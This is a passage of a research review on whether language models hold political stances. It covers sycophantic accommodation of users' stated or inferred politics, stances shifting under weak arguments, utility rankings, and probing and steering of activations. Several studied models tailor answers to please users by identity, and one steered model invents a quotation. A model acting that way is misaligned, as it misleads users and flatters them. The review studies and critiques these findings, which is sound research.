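A model might take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as information about the user or as a request to answer the way a conservative Republican would. If it takes the sentence as a request, the experiment mostly shows that models can play political roles, which earlier studies had already established.

Törnberg and Schimmel concede that instruction-following probably explains some of the shift, but they give two reasons why it can't explain all of it. One is that models predicted the asker wanted a Democratic answer even without a cue. This is evidence about how models interpret the default prompt, but it doesn't establish how they interpret the cue.

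Their other reason is that the models with the strongest left lean by default moved the furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that if the models were only following an instruction, those with the strongest lean should have moved least. But role-playing would also produce a positive correlation. If all six models imitated the same stock conservative, they would end up in about the same place, so the ones that started furthest left would have moved furthest.

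The correlation is also fragile. With only six models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. And the default lean enters both of the quantities being correlated, because the shift is the default lean minus the lean with the cue. If $B$ is the default lean and $C$ is the lean with the cue, then:

$$\text{corr}(B,\,B-C)=\frac{\text{Var}(B)-\text{Cov}(B,C)}{\sigma_B\,\sigma_{B-C}}$$

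If $B$ and $C$ are unrelated and vary equally between models, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, even without any accommodation. In this experiment, the shares of Democratic-leaning answers varied about four times as much with the conservative cue as without it. That would reduce the artificial correlation to about 0.24, so arithmetic may not explain most of the observed correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel do not discuss this problem.

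*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) compared how models respond when the user claims to be a politician ("I am") and when the prompt tells the model to be that politician ("You are"). The models were given 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool. In the detailed results, which are for GPT-3.5, the model's match with the conservative CDU-CSU rose from 55% to 63% when the user claimed to be Friedrich Merz, then the group's parliamentary leader, and to 68% when the prompt told the model that it was Merz. For the leader of the Greens, the "I am" version had the larger effect.

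Batzner and colleagues therefore prefer the word "personalization" to "sycophancy". The similarity could mean that GPT-3.5 treated a user's identity as a role to play. It could also mean that GPT-3.5 played roles badly, since it still matched two other parties better than the far-right AfD when told it was the AfD's leader.

Newer evidence suggests that models can distinguish a role they are given from the identity of the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a political persona and varied the user's politics separately. The model's persona explained up to 25% of the variation in its stance, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user could move it. If mentioning the user's identity worked only by giving the model a role, a model that already had one should have reacted quite differently. Some of the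 shift in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment is probably real accommodation, but their cue cannot show how much.

### Labels, opinions and loaded words

Models respond differently to a user who names their political group than to one who argues for a position. Fu and colleagues asked 13 models to comment on short news items and had three models, two of them among the 13, rate the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others included a first-person argument for the left or the right without naming a group.

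The group label moved all 13 models towards the group's usual politics. But the models most affected by labels tended to be the least affected by arguments (a rank correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's answers to left-wing and right-wing users differed by 4.6 points with labels and 10.3 with arguments. Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points with labels, but with arguments the model moved away from the user's side.

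When a self-described conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B shifted almost 7 points to the right. This is hard to call flattery, because it moved them away from the view the user had just expressed. The models seem to have responded to what a typical conservative would think instead of what this user said. The exact figures are uncertain because the rating models often disagreed on prompts that included both an identity and an opinion, but a sycophancy test that uses only stated opinions would miss this behaviour.

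The wording of a question can also reveal the asker's politics. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped contested terms, open-weight models reversed their position in an average of 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%. The open-weight models reversed in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of free-text pairs, and the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the texts. The low average for closed models is a poor guide to any particular one, since GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

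Such terms can also change what a question means, so not all of these reversals count as accommodation. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues isolated the effect of who is asking by keeping the survey questions fixed and placing an invented user biography before each one. They combined five attributes to create 2,700 user profiles. On a five-point scale, the gap between the answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna.

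The user's race, gender, age and education made very little difference to the answers. In the open-weight models, stated ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation in answers after allowing for the other factors, and no other attribute accounted for more than 2%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that demographic details would also shift the answers, but that prediction mostly failed. The models seem to respond to what users say about their own politics, and much less to the views one could guess from their age or race.

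The asymmetry also ran in the opposite direction here. Averaged over loaded terms and loaded premises, wording that favoured the more liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points from the baseline, while wording that favoured the other side moved them by 0.23. The comparison is rough because the baseline used different questions, but the result is another reason not to treat Törnberg and Schimmel's eightfold ratio as true of language models in general.

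### Users who reveal their views in conversation

Few people state their party before asking a question. In Timoneda's study, scripted users chatted with six systems, gradually revealed their views on a topic over seven messages, and then asked a plain question such as "So should abortion be legal?" The users never asked for a conservative or liberal answer, but they pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the answers from the 7,500 conversations, and an answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

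On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every system moved towards the user's opinion. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- GPT-5.5 took a position and adjusted it to each user.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservative users but gave liberal users centrist answers.
- Gemma 4 31B refused everyone.
- Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost no one else, and did not adopt their view when it answered.

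Studies that drop refusals from the data would miss what Claude did here, because whether a model gives an opinion can depend on who is asking, even if the opinion itself does not. Claude may have given conservative users more answers because it disagreed with them, but it answered so rarely that Timoneda's statistical checks could not establish how its stance varied with the user.

Accommodation mostly stopped on topics that Timoneda had classified as settled. Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism for every user. The exception was Grok, which accommodated climate sceptics the most. A rule of "agree with the user" would not produce this pattern unless it also depended on the topic. Timoneda's theory predicts this, because a firm answer on a settled question does a developer little harm. Any claim that models have conditional dispositions needs specific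 predictions like this one, though two settled topics and two contested ones (one of them Catalan independence) are a small sample.

Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control to users who had talked only about abortion, so it must have guessed their views on gun control from their views on abortion. All six systems could place users correctly on a left-right scale after the conversation. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably identified people's politics from forum posts, even from posts that were not explicitly about politics.

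Longer arguments seem to produce a lot of agreement. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play users with five political outlooks, who argued with chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. They report that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. The simulated users had instructions to win the argument, so these figures partly measure how easily the chatbots are persuaded, which is a different weakness from guessing what someone wants to hear.

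Bisbee and colleagues also looked at 7,674 real conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 to 1, counting phrases such as "undocumented worker" as liberal and "illegal immigrant" as conservative. A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's, and controlling for the topic barely changed this. When they compared different conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42. But repeating someone's vocabulary is a fairly weak form of agreement, since people often do it out of politeness or to make sure they are talking about the same thing.

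### What happens in real accounts?

Chatbots increasingly keep notes about their users, so a clue from one conversation can affect another. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models short stored memories about a user and had them answer questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. Although the search results were the same every time, the models cited more right-leaning sources when the memory identified the user as a Republican or as someone who distrusted the mainstream media. The memory about distrust also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points.

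Hagar wrote those memories to be clear and relevant, but the memories a chatbot has stored about a real user may be mostly about recipes and work emails. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) therefore tested real accounts in the last four days before the midterms. In its study, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

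Turning memory on moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move an answer from the 50th percentile to the 54th. ChatGPT gave an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The answers seemed to differ in what they emphasised. Unlike Hagar, CITP found no substantial difference in the sources. These results are preliminary, and CITP warns that the numbers may change.

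This effect is much smaller than those in the experiments with explicit cues. On CITP's seven-point scale, 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points, which implies a gap of about 0.17 points, or roughly 3% of the scale's length, between Democratic and Republican users. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, the gap between liberal and conservative biographies was 15% to 37% of the length of that study's scale.

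The comparison is imperfect because the questions and models differed. Asking where Senate candidates stand on corruption leaves less room for a model's own stance than asking whether it agrees with a policy. ChatGPT probably knew little about some participants' politics, which would lower the average effect. It may also have had access to a user's name and rough location with memory off, so the experiment measures what memory adds, not the whole effect of the user's identity.

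How far a model's answers shift probably depends heavily on how clearly users signal their politics. A model whose answers cross the political centre when someone says "as a conservative Republican" may hardly shift for a Republican who just asks about tariffs. The large shifts come from unmistakable signals, so they are a poor estimate of what most users get. People who spend an hour arguing about immigration with a chatbot probably get a shift somewhere in between.

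### Is the language of a question a clue to the asker?

A question in Chinese probably comes from someone who lives in China or has ties to it. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects what models write. The study combined 60 political issues related to the United States or China with 100 writing tasks, and gave the prompts in English and Chinese to two American and two Chinese models.

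All four models wrote more favourably about issues related to China in Chinese. The share of entirely positive texts rose from 10.9% to 30.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama 3.3. Overall, language made slightly more difference than whether the model was American or Chinese.

Some of this is a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese, since entirely positive texts about American issues also became more common. But that can't explain why the two Chinese models also became more critical of the United States. The share of mostly or entirely negative texts on American issues rose from about 19% to 30% for both, while it fell slightly for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3.

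A model could produce these results by adapting to a Chinese reader, or because it learned about Xi Jinping from different texts in each language. In the second case, the prompt's language affects which associations the model draws on, much as an earlier question does for a human respondent. Both explanations are compatible with a conditional disposition, because the stance shifts in a predictable direction with context. To tell them apart, a researcher could keep the prompt in English and say that the asker lives in Beijing, or write it in Chinese and say that the asker is an American student practising the language.

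Language has a less consistent effect on general political questionnaires. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave five models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass and averaged their scores across a neutral prompt and five Argentine political roles. All five stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant in both languages. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 scored 1.05 points further right in Spanish and GPT-4o scored 0.28 points further left, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral showed no clear change. On the social axis, GPT-5.2 became more libertarian in Spanish and Qwen became more authoritarian.

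These shifts can be large enough to change how models rank. GPT-3.5 was economically to the left of GPT-4o in English but to its right in Spanish. Adapting to a typical Spanish speaker doesn't easily explain this, because it would probably move the models in roughly the same direction. Translation differences don't easily explain it either, since all the models answered the same translations, although each model may have reacted to them differently.

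The lack of a common direction fits with what Debevc and colleagues found on the same test, where the effects of language were small and followed no cultural pattern. Few Political Compass statements are about a particular country, so the language gives little indication of which answer a reader would prefer. It gives a strong indication on issues such as Taiwan or Hong Kong, where Lim and Röttger found some of their largest differences.

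## Do a model's stances fit together across issues and hold under argument?

People's opinions tend to be connected. Someone who wants higher unemployment benefits will often also want higher taxes on the rich, and will usually defend both views for a while when a friend disagrees. A model could give the same answer under every wording of a question without showing either pattern, so researchers have also tested whether a model's stances fit together and whether it keeps them when challenged.

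### Coherence within and between policy areas

Early results on coherence were mixed. Ceron and colleagues labelled 193 of their voting-advice statements by policy area and scored each model from −1 (opposes the policy) to 1 (supports it), using only the statements on which it had passed every reliability test. The two largest models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, were left-wing on welfare and the environment but right-wing on law and order, as mentioned earlier. They also moderately supported tight public finances, which is hard to combine with a bigger welfare state, and had no clear position on restricting migration.

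A score near zero can mean that a model gave too few reliable answers to show a pattern. Both models had enough reliable answers in every area, so this probably doesn't explain the low migration scores. Mixed answers can also come from a considered position, such as wanting both to admit more refugees and to deport more convicted criminals.

People's values are not tightly connected either. *Randomness, Not Representation* sorted 65 countries into groups using six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, and then tried to recover the groups from only one or two of those dimensions. This worked little better than chance, both with real survey data and with answers from models playing people from each country. Weak links between a model's stances on different issues are therefore poor evidence that it has no opinions.

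Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several open models, and compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, translations, and multiple-choice and free-text formats. The large models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. Post-trained models were also inconsistent on similar topics to people, with steadier answers on women's rights than on euthanasia.

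The comparison by Moore and colleagues probably overstates how consistent models are relative to people. They measured how far a model's probabilities moved between questions, but for people they had only the answer each person chose. A model whose support for euthanasia falls from 55% to 45% scores less than a tenth of the maximum inconsistency, while a person who switches from yes to no scores the maximum.

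The same measure may explain why Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than models with post-training, whereas Kandlinger and colleagues found them very inconsistent. A model that gives every option equal probability would get a perfect consistency score without favouring any of them, and base models often come close to equal probabilities when researchers balance the order of the options.

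### From pairs of choices to a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a more demanding test of coherence: whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of hundreds of unrelated outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to the United States introducing a carbon tax. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes and asked the model which it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as a reply. They generally asked each question ten times and repeated it with the options swapped, so that a habit of choosing "A" would cancel out. From the replies, they calculated the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

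They then looked for a set of utilities, which are numbers representing how much the model favours each outcome, that would reproduce these probabilities. Their formula treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

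$\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose three policies have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. The formula therefore predicts choices the researchers have not yet seen, and many of these predictions will fail if the model has no consistent ranking.

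The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, also became rarer. A respondent who chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate was below 1% for the largest of the 23 models.

The rankings also partly matched the models' free-text answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings don't come only from the A-or-B format, although the open-ended questions also required the model to choose something.

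For the political analysis, the researchers repeated the procedure with 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party representatives. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of rankings differs most. The main direction separated left from right, and most of the models were close together, consistent with the usual finding that models lean left. Because the politicians were simulated, the analysis shows where the models stand relative to Llama's portrayal of American politics.

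### What a forced ranking can show

Coherent choices are strong evidence that a model isn't answering at random, but weaker evidence that it has a preference that affects its other behaviour. Someone who doesn't care which of 150 policies becomes law could always choose the one that comes first in the alphabet. Their choices would contain no cycles, stay the same when the options were swapped, and fit a ranking perfectly. Language models are unlikely to use the alphabet, but they could rank policies by how favourably their training data describes them. Forced choices would reveal that ranking even if it had little effect on anything else.

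One way to test whether a model's ranking reflects real preferences is to let the model say that it has none. *Randomness, Not Representation* used this method to retest the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when a fifth point allowed it to answer "no preference", it did so every time.

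This is a good reason not to describe the forced answers as what GPT-4o "really" thinks about nationality. But the retest was limited to one model and did not include the 150 policies. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright. A model trained to treat lives as equal would choose the neutral option whether or not it favored some nationalities. The retest also compared only one life with one life, where nationality could serve as a tie-breaker, and a tie-breaker cannot explain why a model would choose one Japanese person over five Americans.

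The ten-to-one figure has a problem of its own, however. The researchers calculated it by fitting a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the gap between their values of $b$. With a gap of 0.46, the rate is 10 when $a$ is 0.2 but only 1.6 when $a$ is 1. A small difference between countries can therefore produce a large exchange rate when the number of people has little effect on the model's choices.

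Changing one of the options slightly, as Converse suggested, is a better test of indifference, and *Utility Engineering* includes a non-political example. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the researchers raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. GPT-4o seems to have ranked the two options, and to have answered "A" when they were nearly tied.

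The two studies also differ on how much the format matters. *Randomness, Not Representation* gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. That threshold is lower than it sounds, because national averages hide most of the disagreement within each country. In *Utility Engineering*, the rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and long passages of unrelated code. But a correlation doesn't detect a shift that moves all the answers equally, and every version still required the model to choose an option. The order of a model's preferences may well be more stable than its position on any one scale.

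### Keeping a position under argument

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, tested whether 12 models would keep their side when the prompt argued with them. Each model first responded in free text to 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, and a classifier decided whether it agreed. It then responded to two further versions of each statement, written by another model. One version rephrased the statement and added an argument for it as a rhetorical question. The other negated the statement and argued for the negation. A stance was stable if the model kept its side throughout, which gives four types:

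| Type of stance | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable left | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Unstable left | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Stable right | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Unstable right | 17.1% | 21.1% |

Models with a right-wing default are rare, so the researchers made the right-leaning ones by giving left-leaning models further training on right-wing answers.

The left-leaning models changed sides on 52% of the topics and the right-leaning ones on 42%. Stances that went against a model's overall lean were the least stable. In both groups, about 62% of these were unstable, compared with 48% of the left-wing stances in left-leaning models and 32% of the right-wing stances in right-leaning models. These results are consistent with a general lean making individual stances more stable, although the samples are small.

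Some of the instability may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the arguments. The counter-argument prompts also negate the statement, so a model that tends to agree with any statement will appear to have changed its stance. Testing the negated statement without an argument would have separated the two effects.

The stability labels predict other behaviour. Kabir and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each plain statement and measured semantic entropy, which is high when the responses differ in meaning. In the best case, a randomly chosen unstable topic had higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal some of a model's instability before anyone argues with it. Training towards the right turned about 60% of the unstable stances into stable right-wing ones, but converted stable left-wing stances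 much less often.

Stable stances also seemed to resist persona prompts that told the model to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. But the criterion was lenient, because a model could adopt the opposite side and still count as faithful to its original stance if it gave up the new position under argument. The result is therefore easier to reconcile with the large shifts Debevc and colleagues produced by giving models political roles.

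### Pressure to take a side

Pressure can also come from having to make a decision. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models play through 20 four-stage scenarios. In one scenario, police install AI cameras to stop muggings, and a privacy group asks the character to sue. Crime then falls, but the character gets a warning for a minor infraction and finally ends up in a file of suspects by mistake. Three judge models rated the values in each response, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

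The scenarios mostly made the models' positions firmer without changing their direction. No model's average moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. The judges rated how firmly the models committed to a position at an average of 4.47 out of 5 in the scenarios, compared with 3.08 for direct political questions.

The largest shift, 8.5 points, is slightly larger than it looks on a 200-point scale because the judges did not use the whole scale. They scored a clearly left-leaning sample answer at about 50 and a clearly right-leaning one at about −62, so the shift covers about 8% of the range between them. They also scored a balanced answer at 15.5, so the seven models with averages between 25 and 39 were closer to balanced than they look. The eighth, Grok 4.1, averaged −8.

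Each average also covers 20 scenarios, so movements in opposite directions can offset each other. Llama, for example, moved towards supporting a carbon tax during the scenario on that issue. Models with left-of-centre averages did not always take left-wing positions. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage, and none of the eight models supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate a model's own tendencies from those of the character it plays. The scenarios also don't present a sustained case against the model's position, so they show little about how easily an argument could persuade the model.

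### Models that know which opinions go together

A model can also change its stances in a coherent way. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models adapt to political context, using 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling the models to take a left-wing or right-wing position had little effect on most of them. Showing them four example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers had a larger effect, particularly on economic questions, and the effect grew as the researchers added examples.

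The examples covered topics such as vaccine mandates and gun control, while one of the test questions was about using taxes to subsidise art. To adapt correctly, a model had to work out what someone with those views on vaccines and guns would probably think about arts funding. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did this fairly reliably in all six languages tested.

When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions so that "yes" became the answer against freedom, most of the other models shifted in the wrong political direction. One explanation is that the examples had changed how readily these models answered "yes" instead of which side they took. The researchers suggest another, that the models may have seen similar questionnaires in training. Under either explanation, the models' shifts on the original questions were not evidence of political understanding.

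The success of the GPT-5 models also makes coherence harder to interpret. A model that has learned which opinions usually go together can produce a coherent set for either side. Its default answers might then be coherent because it combines a few stances with this knowledge, or because it imitates a familiar type of person. Both would produce an orderly ranking of policies, so coherence alone does not favour a fixed stance over a conditional disposition.

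### Why some stances move and others don't

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 questions, mostly about international disputes. They recorded each model's stance when asked directly, then asked again with an argument against that stance, with arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and with the question translated into a relevant local language. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these variations changed the stance. Grok-3-mini's stance changed on five issues, while Mistral 7B's changed on 19.

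How often the models changed their answers varied just as much by issue. No model changed its answer that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. But every model changed its answer at least once on whether religion should play a role in politics, and eight of the nine did so on whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring.

The models generally changed their stances less often on issues where all nine had started on the same side. They later changed in 29 of 99 cases on those 11 issues, compared with 69 of 117 on the other 13. Agreement between models from different companies may mean that most of their training text favors the same side, or that the question has a fairly clear factual answer, as with whether the kafala system, which ties migrant workers' legal status to their employers, is abusive.

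The Arab Spring question is different because several causes clearly contributed. GPT-5 first answered that democratic aspirations were the main driver, but also mentioned corruption and unemployment. After a brief counter-argument, it said that corruption and unemployment had driven the protests and that democracy was a means to justice and dignity. It gave nearly the same considerations both times but weighted them differently. Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts this kind of change in people who have reasons on both sides, even if they have learned nothing new.

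Some of the recorded changes are probably not changes of stance. One question was whether Palestinians are entitled to their land, and the reversed version was whether Israelis are entitled to theirs. Answering yes to both could reflect the view that both peoples have a claim, but it is scored as a reversal. Eight of the nine models had at least one recorded change on this issue, compared with none on whether Palestinians are oppressed.

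A stance can also be hard to change because the developer intended it. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands, and none of the techniques changed this. Training on Chinese text or deliberate post-training could explain it. This persistence shows that the stance is stable, but it isn't evidence that the model would respond sensibly to a good reason to abandon it.

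### When changing sides is reasonable

*PReSS* labels every change of stance after an argument as instability. This is misleading, because we don't usually think stubborn people's opinions are more real than those of people who can be persuaded. A change is a problem if the model would have changed its stance in response to any argument, however weak.

The arguments in Alali and colleagues' study were weak. One prompt included only the statement that Turkey considers Greek control of the Aegean islands a source of instability, then asked which country was justified. That statement adds almost no information if the model's training data already covered the dispute.

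The results also suggest that the models weren't weighing the arguments very carefully. An argument against the model's stance changed it in 45 cases, and arguments for both sides changed it in 37. Mistral accounts for most of the difference, and for the other eight models the figures are 31 and 29. If the models were responding to the content of the arguments, a one-sided argument should have changed their stances much more often than a balanced pair. The comparison is imperfect because the question sometimes changed too. On the war in Ukraine, for example, one version asked who was justified and another asked who should own Crimea.

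A cleaner experiment would keep the question fixed and vary only the quality of the argument. A model that responds to reasons should shift its stance more after a strong argument than after a weak one of the same length, and it should not shift back when the user merely repeats the original claim.

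## Does anything inside the model correspond to a political stance?

The evidence discussed so far comes from what models write. A model that favours higher taxes and a model that imitates someone who does could write the same things, so some researchers have looked inside the models instead. This requires full access to a model's internal workings, so most have used open-weight models that are small by current standards.

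A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each one. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single activation, but combinations of them often correspond to a recognisable property of the text, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative.

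### Finding a political direction

A linear probe is a formula that predicts some property of a text from the activations the text produces:

$$\hat{y}=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_nh_n+b$$

The $h$ values are the activations, the $w$ values are weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and $b$ is zero. A text with activations of 2 and 1 scores 0.8, and a text with activations of 0 and 3 scores −0.6. If positive means conservative, the first text counts as conservative and the second as liberal. Researchers choose the weights that work best on texts whose politics they know, then test the probe on other texts. The weights also define a direction, because changing the activations in proportion to them raises the score fastest.

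In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three open models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. The prompt gave little more than the politician's name. The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the model's activations, each politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale that political scientists calculate from voting records. In each model, the best probe's predictions for politicians it had not seen had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with their actual positions. When the researchers shuffled the positions at random, the correlation was only about 0.15, so the probes can't predict an arbitrary set of positions from the activations.

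The researchers also applied the same probes, without further training, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant. The probes' success with politicians might reflect published voting scores that the model had memorised, but that can't explain the result for news outlets, which have no voting records in Congress.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find where political information appears in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam measured the probability that a probe scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and reached about 0.945 near the final layer. The model seems to build up the distinction gradually instead of relying on a few telltale words.

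The activations also contain more political information than the model uses when asked to name a tweet's party. Llama named the right party for only 64.4% of the tweets. At layer 18, the two parties' average probe scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled tweets and Llama had to answer without examples.

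A single left-right direction may also combine political issues that are better measured separately. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B's activations for pro-market statements overlapped with those for statements about civil liberty, which they classify as left-leaning. They therefore trained separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. This seems sensible for models that can be left-wing on welfare and right-wing on law and order.

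### Whose politics does the probe detect?

A model that can tell Republican text from Democratic text has represented other people's politics. It can do this without holding a political view of its own, just as a journalist can place every senator on a left-right scale while having any politics or none.

Kim and colleagues had Mistral 7B write an essay on immigration and applied a probe to each token. The probe's readings were liberal where the essay described the benefits of immigration and conservative where it described the problems. Any stance Mistral has on immigration presumably did not change partway through the essay, so the probe was tracking the side that the text was presenting at that point.

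The readings can also differ from the stance a model takes. Across essays on many issues, the readings gave weak evidence of a conservative skew in Mistral. But when the researchers had Mistral complete sentences beginning "I believe that", its answers were liberal on average. A probe would be better evidence of a stance if its readings predicted which side the model takes when the prompt leaves the choice open.

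Tam goes further and argues that the direction in Llama represents the politics of the model's user. This would help explain why answers shift when a user claims to be a conservative Republican. But the tweets came from politicians, and the steering experiments changed the model's activations, not the user. To test Tam's claim, a researcher could change only who is asking, then check whether the probe's output changes before the model answers and whether blocking that change keeps the answer from shifting.

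### Pushing the activations

A probe can show that information is present, but not that it affects what the model writes. To test that, researchers add a steering vector to the activations while the model is writing:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the political direction and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push and which way. Kim and colleagues took $v$ from the probe's weights. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts, scaled to a length of one:

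$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{conservative}}-\mu_{\text{liberal}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{conservative}}-\mu_{\text{liberal}}\rVert}$$

Steering can shift the political slant of a model's text, within limits. Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 short statements on nine issues while steering the models at different strengths, and GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement. Steering strength correlated with slant at 0.61 for Llama 2 7B and at 0.40 and 0.38 for the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. Strengths beyond the range they used made the text incoherent.

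Tam's pushes at layer 18 reversed some of Llama's stances. Llama continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage after a push to the left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. It attributed the second view to a real Republican congressman, in a quotation it seems to have invented. A push also changed its advice on where to live, from Austin and Portland to Oklahoma City and Omaha, but did not make its advice on buying a car noticeably more partisan. The results look more like a switch to a different kind of speaker, with different sources and tastes as well as opinions, because a change in the model's opinion of health insurance would not affect which cities it recommends.

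When Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on the Political Compass Test, its score moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt. A steering vector from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model probably uses some of the same political representation in all of these languages. However, at the strength used for the main results, steering in the liberal direction raised the number of invalid answers in Turkish from under one to about 33 of the 62, and a score based on the remaining 29 is hard to interpret. The Slovenian result is better evidence because almost no answers were invalid at the same strength.

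These experiments show that intervening on the direction can change a model's stance, but not that the model relies on the direction when there is no intervention. Adding "answer as a Marxist" to the prompt also changes the stance, and that doesn't show that a Marxist persona produces the model's default answers.

Removing the direction is a more relevant test:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

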